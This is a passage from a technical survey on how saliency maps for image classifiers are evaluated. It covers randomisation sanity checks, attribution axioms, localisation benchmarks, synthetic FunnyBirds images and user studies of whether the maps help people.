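A map should depend on the classifier's weights, because they contain everything it learned in training. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing the new maps with the old ones. A map that stays the same can't help find faults in what the classifier learned.

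Another test uses networks trained on images with shuffled labels until they have memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses gives the same map of a CT scan as one trained on real diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector.

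The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient × image depended on whether the comparison between maps included the signs of their values. A bird's outline stayed visible after several layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply the gradient by the photo's pixel values. But randomisation scrambled the signs, so the signed correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

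### Why good maps can fail and noise can pass

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of photos can make a saliency method fail a sanity check. If a photo shows one object in the centre, even a random network may respond mostly to that object. The maps for the trained and random networks then look alike, and both may be correct.

They built tasks where the maps for a random network and a trained network ought to differ. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked both photos for the random network, but for the trained network both it and the plain gradient marked only the espresso. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights after all.

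Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in the comparison itself. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the classifier and drew fresh noise every time would do very well. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

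Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising a network from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whatever its weights, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with their original values after a layer was randomised, because the network has connections that skip layers, so a map that changed completely would be misleading.

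In the paper's own removal test, which replaced patches with blurred ones, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient methods. That ranking may contain errors, but the randomisation test can't justify rejecting it, because that test gives noise a top score.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two repairs. One averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Gradient methods then did worse, and the largest gap between methods on a VGG-16 narrowed from 0.38 to 0.34. The other repair randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

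$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A higher score is better because a network that has lost everything it learned should produce a less orderly map.

With this second repair, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original conclusion. Dividing by the original complexity may have contributed to this reversal, because it favours maps that start out simple. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below random maps, which should come last.

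Hedström and colleagues then rated the tests themselves from 0 to 1, by whether their results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under destructive ones. In each of the 16 settings, at least one repaired test scored higher than the original, often by less than the margin of error, and no test scored above 0.74. The maps from every saliency method they tried changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so the test rejected none of the methods when used as a yes-or-no check, although it would still reject an edge detector.

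### Other classes and similar photos

A map should also differ between classes when the classifier uses different evidence for them. Attention rollout fails this condition, and so does the masking model that produced one mask for both an elephant and a zebra. A deletion test on "elephant" alone can miss this fault, because a mask that covers both animals still removes the elephant.

Stability means that a tiny change to the photo shouldn't greatly change the map. A strict version requires a fixed number $L$ such that

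$$\lVert S(x_1) - S(x_2) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $S$ is the map. Without stability, two photos that look identical and get the same prediction could have unrelated explanations.

The plain gradient fails this condition in networks built from ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network computes a different linear function in each region of its input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between regions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attacks that exploit these jumps. They make almost invisible edits to a photo that change the map substantially while the prediction stays nearly the same.

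A saliency map that changes sharply between similar inputs can still be accurate. Suppose a classifier outputs the larger of two pixel values. At (1, 0.99), only the first pixel affects the output under very small changes, and at (0.99, 1), only the second does. The gradient correctly shifts from one pixel to the other. A stable map would have to give both pixels some credit, which describes the classifier's behaviour over a wider neighbourhood. SmoothGrad does this by averaging gradients over nearby inputs. Requiring stability therefore changes what the map describes, as well as removing noise.

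### Adding a constant to every pixel

Some changes to the input shouldn't affect the map. For example, if a program subtracts an average value from every pixel, a classifier can compensate exactly by adjusting its constant terms, so the map should stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) calls this requirement input invariance.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier shows how a method can fail. It has weights (3, 1, 2) and a constant term of 0. If we add 4 to every pixel and change the constant term to −24, each photo still gets the same output as before.

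| Version | Pixels | Output | Gradient | Gradient × image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 5, 2) | 12 | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 5, 4) |
| Shifted | (5, 9, 6) | 12 | (3, 1, 2) | (15, 9, 12) |

The gradient meets this condition, but gradient × image does not, because its ranking of the pixels reverses. Integrated Gradients fails in the same way if its reference image stays at zero, but not if the reference shifts with the photo.

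A deletion test that sets removed pixels to zero can't detect this failure. As shown earlier, gradient × image gives the best possible order for removing pixels in that test on any linear classifier, so both contradictory rankings get the best score. This can happen because zero stands for a different colour in the shifted version.

### What the axioms rule out

Some conditions have the form of mathematical axioms, which one can check from a method's formula without running an experiment. Completeness requires a map's values to add up to the difference between the class score on the photo, $x$, and on a reference image, $x'$:

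$$\sum_i S_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The map then accounts for the whole score without counting anything twice. Occlusion does not meet this condition. In the toy classifier that needs either part A or part B, hiding each part alone lowers the score by 0.05, for a total of 0.10, but hiding both lowers it by 0.90. In the version that needs both parts, hiding each part alone lowers the score by 0.85, for a total of 1.70.

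Sensitivity requires that if a photo differs from the reference in just one feature and the outputs differ, the map gives that feature a nonzero value, since it is the only possible cause of the difference. The plain gradient fails this condition on $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero.

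Implementation invariance requires the same map for two networks that give the same output for every input, because a map is supposed to describe what the classifier computes, however the calculation is arranged. For example, suppose one network outputs $r(x) = \max(0, x)$ and another outputs $2r(x) - r(x)$, which is the same function. For positive $x$, the gradient is 1 in both networks. Guided backpropagation gives 1 for the first network but 2 for the second, because it drops the −1 contributed by the second term.

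These axioms are too weak to rule out the useless uniform map from earlier, which satisfies all three if it gives each of $n$ pixels the value $(f(x) - f(x'))/n$. This map is also as stable as the class score, and its value changes with the classifier's weights.

Stronger axioms exclude the uniform map. One requires a value of zero for any pixel that never affects the output. Only the Shapley values satisfy this axiom together with completeness, equal treatment of interchangeable pixels, and additivity (a pixel's value for the sum of two functions is the sum of its values for each). But the Shapley values still depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

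*Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows how attributions depend on the reference, using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give each input half the credit. With (1, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the second input, since only that input changed. Both answers satisfy the axioms, so the user has to choose the reference.

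### Maps that give the answer away

A trained saliency model can pass a sufficiency test without showing any evidence, because its choice of region can encode the class, as with the sparse pixels that Carter and colleagues selected.

Suppose half of a set of photos show cats and half show dogs, and every photo has the same plain blue sky in both top corners. The saliency model keeps only the top left corner of each cat photo and only the top right corner of each dog photo. The table gives the probability that the photo shows a cat.

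| Visible part | If chosen at random | If chosen by the saliency model |
|---|---|---|
| Blue left corner | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue right corner | 0.5 | 0 |

The position of the blue pixels reveals the class, even though the pixels themselves contain no information about the animal. A new network trained on these masked photos would be right every time, so the map would seem perfectly sufficient. The mask's shape could also encode the class, much as the outline of the removed pixels does in retraining tests.

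Testing the map on the original classifier is safer because that classifier never learned the code. But it may still happen to respond to certain shapes or positions, and training a saliency model against it rewards the model for finding them. Dabkowski and Gal's smoothness penalty and random replacements make these responses harder to exploit, but they don't test whether the model has exploited them.

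*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem arises when the network that selects the region is trained together with the network that predicts the class from it. The paper's test, EVAL-X, instead trains the predicting network on randomly chosen parts of images. Their position is then unrelated to the class, so the network gives the class a probability of 0.5 when shown a blue corner, and the map scores badly.

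A subtler kind of signalling can still do well on this test. Suppose a classifier recognises cats by their ears, and each photo also contains two weak clues that each independently indicate the right animal 70% of the time. A saliency model hides the ears and shows whichever clue agrees with the classifier's answer. The visible clue is then right in 91% of photos, because both clues are wrong in only 9%. If the model always showed the first clue, that clue would be right in 70%. The extra accuracy comes from using the hidden ears to choose which clue to show.

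Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition in *Explanations that Reveal All through the Definition of Encoding*. A map signals the class if the choice of region gives information about the class that the region's contents don't. They prove that earlier tests, including EVAL-X, don't detect every such case, and propose a score called STRIPE-X that penalises the extra information.

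### Completeness against local dependence

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that two reasonable conditions, completeness and weak dependence, cannot both hold. Completeness here requires only that the network's output can be computed from the map and the image, which is looser than requiring the map's values to sum to a particular total. Weak dependence requires the map to stay the same within any region where the network is a single linear function, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, because the network responds to each pixel in the same way throughout that region.

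With $D$ pixels, the linear function has $D + 1$ parameters: one weight per pixel and the constant $b$. If one fixed map determined the output at every point in the region, it would also determine all these parameters, but the map has only $D$ numbers. With one pixel, for example, the gradient is 2 for both $2x + 1$ and $2x + 3$, so it doesn't determine which function produced the output.

Strictly, the count also requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters. Otherwise, a map could pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, although nobody could read it.

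Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but not weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, using (0, 0) as the reference.

| Point | Integrated Gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 3.5) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) |

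At all three points, a small change to the first input matters three times as much as the same change to the second. Integrated Gradients can give a different result because it compares each point with the reference, and most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies where the second input matters more. Srinivas and Fleuret consider its first two results counter-intuitive. The theorem shows that one map can't measure both the effect of a small change and each input's contribution to the difference from the reference, but it doesn't settle which of these a user should measure.

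Their way out is to give credit to the constants inside the network too. For a ReLU network with constants $b_j$, the output is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

Together, the pixel gradients and the terms for the constants satisfy both conditions, but they do not form a saliency map with one number per pixel. To draw such a map, which they call approximate, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale them and add up the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that this map, FullGrad, satisfies completeness exactly. That is true of the formula above but not of the rescaled map.

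### What a complete map can hide

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a map to infer how a classifier behaves can be no better than random guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two functions is the sum of their maps. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

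For example, compare the one-input functions $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$. Both are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so with 0 as the reference, every complete method gives the input $x = 1$ the value 1 for both functions. But if $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.88.

Suppose somebody uses the map to decide whether raising the input would raise the output. If they answer yes with probability $q$ when the map shows 1, they are right with probability $q$ for $f$ and $1 - q$ for $g$. For any $q$, the average is one half, the same as for a coin toss. Linearity extends the problem to many inputs, because adding up functions like these gives a larger function.

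The theorem proves that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen with trained networks and ordinary photos. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the correct answer to this question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Running the model repeatedly can then work better than many complex methods, and in this example running it once at 1.1 is enough.

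The theorem does not imply that saliency methods must disagree, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* draws that conclusion from it. In the example with one input, all complete methods give the same attribution, which still doesn't show which way the output will move.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when two features are so strongly correlated that equally good models can rely on either one. Suppose one model relies on snow and another on the white muzzle. A faithful ranking must put snow first for the first model and the muzzle first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete one must put every pair of features in order.

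"Complete" has a different meaning here from the completeness axiom, and "stable" means stable when the model changes, rather than the photo. Someone checking one particular polar bear classifier can give up this stability, because it doesn't matter what another classifier would have used. A scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the data can't give it up so easily, and may have to accept a tie between features.

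### Two factors in tension

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet, even when the two do not strictly contradict each other. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) study how this happens when a user adjusts a method's settings. They make a map of the same photo for every class, divide each map by its sum and put the maps side by side as the columns of a matrix. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into separate patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_K$.

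They identify two factors of quality. Stability is $1/\sigma_1$, because a very strong first pattern can amplify noise. This again isn't stability under changes to the photo. Sensitivity is the overall strength of the patterns, which lets maps for different classes differ. A uniform map is very stable but has no sensitivity in the ordinary sense, since it can't distinguish the classes. Maeß and colleagues multiply the two factors:

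$$\text{SSM} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}.$$

The $\gamma$ setting in LRP gives more weight to positive contributions. Raising it made the maps less noisy but also more alike across classes, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had a similar effect. The table shows which setting scored best on each metric, using 100 images per dataset. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. The deletion test stopped after 5% of the pixels had been deleted.

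| Method and dataset | SSM | Deletion | Entropy of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| LRP, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad, ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad, MNIST | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

On ImageNet, LRP scored best on deletion with $\gamma = 0.3$. Maeß and colleagues use this value to illustrate maps that are free of noise but may fail to distinguish the classes. Someone who tuned LRP by deletion alone could therefore lose the differences between classes without noticing.

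A low combined score can have more than one explanation. The score is 1 when all the maps are scaled copies of one another, and with 1,000 classes it could reach $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. The best ImageNet scores were between 1.24 and 1.31, and SmoothGrad on MNIST scored 1.00, the same as a uniform map. Scores this low may mean that the maps for different classes were nearly identical. They could also occur if positive and negative values almost cancelled in one map, because dividing the map by its tiny sum would make its column dominate the matrix.

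A high score also does not require any connection with the classifier. A method that assigned each class its own arbitrary pixel would get the maximum score. The two factors can identify maps that are too noisy or too similar, but faithfulness must be tested separately.

### A checklist for reporting

To address these problems, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, lists ten items that every study using such maps should report. They include which model and output the map explains, what counts as a feature, and which reference the map uses. They also include what replaces missing features, which axioms hold, and how much random sampling affects the result. The rest are at least one randomisation test, at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that may apply.

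The first part is probably the most useful, because it would have exposed many of the mismatches described above. For instance, one map may explain a probability using a black reference, while another explains a raw output using a blurred one. A reader who knows this won't attribute their disagreement to the classifier.

The checklist's requirements for evidence are weaker. It sets no pass marks, and studies can choose their own metrics. A uniform map could meet the stability item with an excellent score. None of the ten items covers whether maps differ between classes or whether a trained saliency model signals the answer. According to the survey, however, a network trained to predict masks needs its own validation.

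## Object boxes, planted answers and human users as standards

A tester can also compare a map with a standard from outside the classifier. One such standard is the boxes that people drew around the objects in many photo collections. Researchers can also build images in which they know where the evidence is, or measure whether maps help people do a task better.

### Hitting the object

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. For each class of object in a photo, the tester makes a map and finds its highest point. A point on an object of that class is a hit, and any other point is a miss. The accuracy for class $c$ is

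$$\text{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c},$$

and the final score is the average over all classes. The paper allowed an error of 15 pixels because some of the maps it compared were only seven cells across.

Box overlap uses the whole marked region. If $S$ is the region above a cut-off and $B$ is the box, their intersection over union is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap B|}{|S \cup B|}.$$

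The overlap score is 1 when the two boxes match perfectly and 0 when they don't overlap. A score below 0.5 usually counts as a localisation error. Dabkowski and Gal reported errors from this kind of test alongside their crop score. Segmentation tests use an exact outline of the object instead of a box.

Pointing accuracy and overlap can rank saliency methods in opposite orders. The contrastive version of excitation backprop subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On GoogLeNet, this subtraction raised pointing accuracy from 79.3% to 85.1% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photos. But it also raised the localisation error on ImageNet from 38.7% to 57.0%, because contrastive maps tend to mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

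Scores also depend on the photos. On PASCAL VOC, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, slightly better than LRP on one of the networks (68.1%). On COCO, whose photos are more crowded, always pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%.

Even the rule for ties between pixels can change the result. Quantus, a software package for testing explanations, counts a hit if any of the pixels with the highest value lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that methods such as LIME give whole segments the same value, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for first place. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage that LIME and KernelSHAP had.

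### Why a faithful map can fail

None of these measures involves running the classifier to check what it used. For the classifier that recognises polar bears only by the snow, a faithful map has an overlap of 0 with an exact outline of the bear and scores a hit only when its point falls within the margin of error around the bear. A program that outlines animals without running the classifier scores 1 on both measures. More generally, if the strongest evidence lies outside the object in a share $q$ of the photos, a faithful map can score at most $1-q$ in the pointing game.

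Overlap also penalises faithful maps of classifiers that do use the animal. If the marked region $S$ lies entirely inside the box $B$, the overlap score is $|S|/|B|$, so a map must fill at least half the box to pass at 0.5. If the classifier needs only the bear's face, and the face fills a tenth of the box, the correct map scores 0.1.

The 2016 paper lists as a failure a photo in which the map for "sink" highlighted the tap, and explains that sinks and taps often appear together. The network had probably learned to recognise sinks by their taps, in which case the map was right and the pointing game counted it as a miss. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias when people assume that the network uses the features they would use, but still considers comparisons with human expectations useful for debugging.

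Users of the pointing game can reply that it was designed to test how well a map picks out one class in a crowded scene. In a photo of a dog catching a frisbee, a map for "frisbee" that peaks on the dog is probably wrong, unless the classifier treats dogs as a sign of frisbees. A deletion test on a single class can miss this fault. Box overlap is also a legitimate measure when the goal is to locate objects with a classifier trained without boxes, because the object is then the right answer, whatever the classifier used to recognise it.

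### Mosaics of several photos

Testing saliency maps on a mosaic of photos removes the need for object boxes. *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) arranges four photos in a square, two of the target class and two of other classes. The Focus score is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the two target photos, so a map that ignores the content should score about 0.5. In a similar test, the grid pointing game, each class appears only once, so the chance level is 0.25 for a grid of four photos and 0.11 for nine, as *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes.

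Mosaics are fairer to the snow map because the snow and the bear are in the same photo, but for the same reason they can't be used to distinguish a map of the snow from a map of the bear. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) concede in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that a background found with only one class leads to high scores, and that a map could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel.

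If one of the other photos shows a husky in snow, the snow classifier finds evidence for "polar bear" in three of the four photos. A faithful map that weights the three equally scores 2/3, while a false map that marks only the bears scores 1. The Focus paper uses this weakness to find biases. It looks for pairs of classes with low scores, and a person then examines the best and worst mosaics. This works only if the saliency method is reliable because, as Fresz and colleagues point out, a low score can be the fault of either the map or the classifier.

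*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids this ambiguity with a test called DiFull, which changes the network so that only one photo in the mosaic can influence the class score. Any importance the map assigns to the other photos is then certainly wrong, whatever the classifier has learned. However, the test uses an altered network, and it still doesn't check the map's details within a photo.

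Mosaic scores rank saliency methods fairly consistently from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.71 for the Focus score on 10,000 ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet50, and it reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found for deletion was 0.48. On VGG11, a smaller network, the mosaic values stayed below 0.6.

Fresz and colleagues also scored negative values, which ought to fall on the other photos in the mosaic. Their specificity measure is the negative share of the total absolute value on those photos. B-cos, a type of network with built-in maps, did well on the Focus score but had a specificity close to 0 because it produced hardly any negative values. So even when mosaics rank methods consistently on one measure, they can rank them differently on another.

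### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) replaces photos with computer-drawn birds. Each bird has a plain body and five parts: a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. The available part designs allow 2,592 combinations, 50 of which serve as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. One human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

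The program removes a beak by redrawing the same bird without one, which leaves no grey patch or outline. The training images also include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that fits the parts still visible, so incomplete birds aren't out of distribution for these networks.

The tester adds up the map's values within each part and treats a part as marked if its share of the total exceeds a cut-off. Completeness then combines four measures:

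$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{O + K + R}{3} + D\right).$$

$O$ is the share of a sufficient set of parts that the map marks, using whichever set fits the map best. $K$ is how often the classifier's answer stays the same when only the marked parts are kept, and $R$ is how often it changes when they are removed. $K$ and $R$ are the sufficiency and destruction tests applied to whole parts instead of pixels. A map that marks everything would do well on all three measures, so $D$ lowers the score for marking parts or background objects that don't matter.

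Correctness works like the single deletion score described earlier, with body parts instead of patches. It is $(1 + \bar\rho)/2$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the map's values and the effects of removing each part, so a random ranking scores about 0.5.

Contrastivity tests whether maps differ between classes. Suppose a bird shares its beak and tail with species A, and its wings and feet with species B. Compared with the map for B, the map for A should give more weight to the beak and tail and less weight to the wings and feet. The score is the fraction of these comparisons that hold.

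Redundant evidence still distorts scores, as it does when testers delete one patch at a time. Under $D$, a part counts as unimportant if removing it alone lowers the raw output by less than 5%, so a map can lose points for correctly marking two parts that can replace each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

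They tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table gives the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity for four methods that work on different types of network.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × image | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

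The best overall result was 0.90, for BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, so its map closely matches its calculation. Every method was weak on correctness. The maps often highlighted the important parts but didn't reliably rank them by importance. Hesse and colleagues doubt that one number is enough to compare methods, and see their benchmark mainly as a way to show strengths and weaknesses.

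### From drawn birds to photographs

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used FunnyBirds and a ResNet-50 to test a method that builds its maps from named concepts, such as "yellow beak". Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are related to Grad-CAM, and IIA is related to Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
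| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

ConEx had an advantage because it received the benchmark's five parts as its concepts. It also weights each concept by how far the class probability falls when that concept's region is blacked out, which is close to what the correctness score measures. Even so, a correctness of 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

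The same paper offers some evidence that results on the birds carry over to photos. On ImageNet, with the same type of network, insertion and deletion both ranked these six methods in the order ConEx, IIA, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM, RISE. Contrastivity on the birds gives the same order, and the other two scores differ only in ranking Ablation-CAM second.

Integrated Gradients is a less encouraging case. It clearly beat Grad-CAM on the birds with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues found it better than Grad-CAM on deletion but worse on insertion. Its scores were mostly close to random in the mosaic tests by Fresz and colleagues.

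Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, and found that their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these distractions. But the backgrounds in FunnyBirds are random, so they contain no information about the species. In photos, snow helps to identify polar bears, and FunnyBirds can't test how well a method reveals that kind of shortcut. Hesse and colleagues accept that their images aren't fully representative and recommend testing on photos as well. They argue that the benchmark is worth using for as long as methods do poorly even on such simple images. This argument is less convincing for methods that succeed on the benchmark, but it is convincing for those that fail, since a method that misranks five cleanly separated parts is unlikely to do better on a cluttered photo.

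### Helping people to spot mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether saliency maps help people notice a classifier's errors. In the study, 320 lay users saw photos with the classifier's answer and confidence, and decided whether each answer was correct. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training photos from the predicted class. The photos were split equally among ones the classifier got right, ordinary ones it got wrong, and adversarial examples.

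| Shown in addition to the answer and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, extremal perturbation (a method that searches for the most effective mask of a fixed size) lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points, or a little under half a standard deviation. Grad-CAM hardly helped, and neither did the map of the most eye-catching object, which a separate program made without any information about the classifier. These two maps helped about equally.

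Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the ImageNet photos by how often each kind occurs. People were right 84.8% of the time when they saw only the answer and its confidence, and up to 88.8% of the time when they also saw a map. An automatic rule that accepted or rejected answers by their confidence was right 80.8% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether localisation scores predicted people's accuracy on each photo. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for overlap and 0.21 for the pointing game. In every other case it lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Some photos had as few as two users per map, which makes the accuracy for each photo noisy and would weaken any real correlation. The test also covered only photos that the classifier got right.

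*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a prediction and its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was almost uncorrelated with how well the maps located the object.

In a harder task, people saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and had to pick the right class. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. When a classifier is mistaken, a faithful map shows what led it to the wrong class and needn't point to the right one, so the second figure doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. Kim and colleagues also asked people which class the classifier had chosen, which is a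 fairer test of the map. When the classifier was wrong, people identified its choice 53.6% of the time.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate several vague qualities on fine scales, because such ratings differ greatly between people. This objection applies less to the four-way choice, which has a definite right answer.

### Learning to predict the classifier

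Colin and colleagues measured understanding more directly. Their participants studied photos together with the classifier's answers, some with saliency maps and some without. They then predicted the classifier's answers on new photos, with no maps to look at. The usefulness of a method after $K$ training photos is

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after training without maps})},$$

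and the overall score combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 photos. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out in the photo, made without the classifier. Each of the three experiments had about 240 participants, or 30 per group.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
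| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, as in the original experiment with snow. After 15 photos, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. So maps helped most in a task where the most informative ones would have failed a box test. Differences between the groups explained about 9% of the variation in people's results for huskies and wolves, and about 4% for leaves.

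No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which parts of an image the classifier uses but not which features it detects there. If two species differ in the shape of their ears, knowing that the ears matter isn't enough to tell them apart, so even a perfectly faithful map could be useless for this task. In support of their explanation, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike.

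In these experiments, as mentioned earlier, faithfulness scores failed to predict usefulness. Some of the methods that scored best on deletion were among the least useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that insertion and μFidelity, which compares a map's values with the effects of changing random groups of pixels, predicted usefulness no better. However, each task involved only six methods, and none helped with the foxes, so these experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship between faithfulness scores and usefulness.

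One objection to user studies is that people can't tell whether a map is faithful. Colin and colleagues answer this well by having participants predict the classifier's output rather than judge the maps. The researchers compared these predictions with the actual output, and hid the maps during the test so that the maps couldn't give the answer away. Testing one method on one task cost about $50. The results still depend on who takes part and which classes they see, and such studies can't show whether the map for a particular photo is right.

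### The wider record

*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared giving people saliency maps with giving them no explanation. Of these 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect (many studies found more than one of these). Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias or fault in the classifier, which fits the husky experiment. The choice of saliency method had surprisingly little influence. Only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

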